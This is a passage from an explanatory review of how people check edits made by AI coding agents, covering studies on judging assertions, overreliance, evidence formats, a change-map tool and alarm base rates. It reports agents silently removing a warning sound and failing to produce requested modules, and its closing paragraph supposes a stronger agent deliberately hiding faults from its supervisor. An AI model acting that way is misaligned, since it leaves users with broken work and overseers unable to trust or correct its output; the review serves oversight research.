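People also struggle with checks written as code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are conditions that should hold when a program runs, such as `price(t, True) <= t`. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Low-quality explanations made them less accurate and more confident. Property-based testing may share this problem, because it often relies on someone approving a rule.

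*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites experiments, done in other settings, in which explanations made people rely more on an AI, whether or not it was right. People overrelied on it less often when they had to think about the task before seeing its answer, although this took more effort. A review tool could likewise ask the shop's owner what a member who spends 100 should pay before showing that the edit changed the price from 90 to 100.

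Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests and code diffs are often the wrong things to show users. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the user has to check whether the tests match the request, which shifts the user's work without reducing it. They recommend evidence that suits the task and the person, such as a preview of a web page or a summary of how a data program handles missing values.

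Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but it is consistent with the other evidence. Its objection applies more to showing people test code than to showing them results. Meta's engineers could often answer a question about one changed value in seconds. Two receipts for the same basket would probably work better for the shop's owner than a diff or an assertion.

Developers may also want to see how an edit changed a program's structure. In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 developers a tool to use on their own projects for a week. It maps a program and highlights the parts an agent added, changed or removed. One developer had asked an agent to make an app more robust and noticed from the map that the agent had removed a warning sound. Another had asked for code to be split into modules and saw that no new modules had appeared. Running that code then showed that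 the agent had also broken it.

Ten of the 12 developers felt more confident in their own understanding of the code, while only two trusted the agent more. That would be good if their understanding improved, but the study didn't test whether they understood the code correctly, and it had no comparison group.

### Stronger agents

The best reason to expect these checks to keep working as models improve is that a supervisor can compare outputs of 90 and 100 whether a student or a frontier model wrote the edit. Better models can also write better tests and proofs. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, better evidence improved reviews more consistently than larger reviewer models or extra votes did.

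Rarer mistakes create a problem of their own. Suppose a check catches 80% of bad edits and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. This is what happens over 1,000 edits as the agent improves:

| Bad edits | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

The check is as accurate as before, but a supervisor who sees mostly false alarms may stop taking the alarms seriously. To keep 64% of its alarms correct with only 10 bad edits, the check would have to wrongly flag less than 0.5% of good edits.

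Stronger agents can also take on larger jobs, which are harder to review. Without the extra tool, three models' average localization score on SilentSwap fell from 0.56 for the smallest third of projects to 0.43 for the largest third. If an agent writes a whole new program, there is no old version to compare it with. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) warns that people may find it harder to keep up with agents' decisions as well as their code.

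The strongest objection is that these experiments don't test a large gap in ability. Guo and colleagues called their reviewers weak because the models were from earlier or smaller generations, but didn't measure the difference in ability. The defects were also unintentional. A much stronger agent trying to hide a fault could choose inputs, descriptions and code structures that its supervisor would be unlikely to question.
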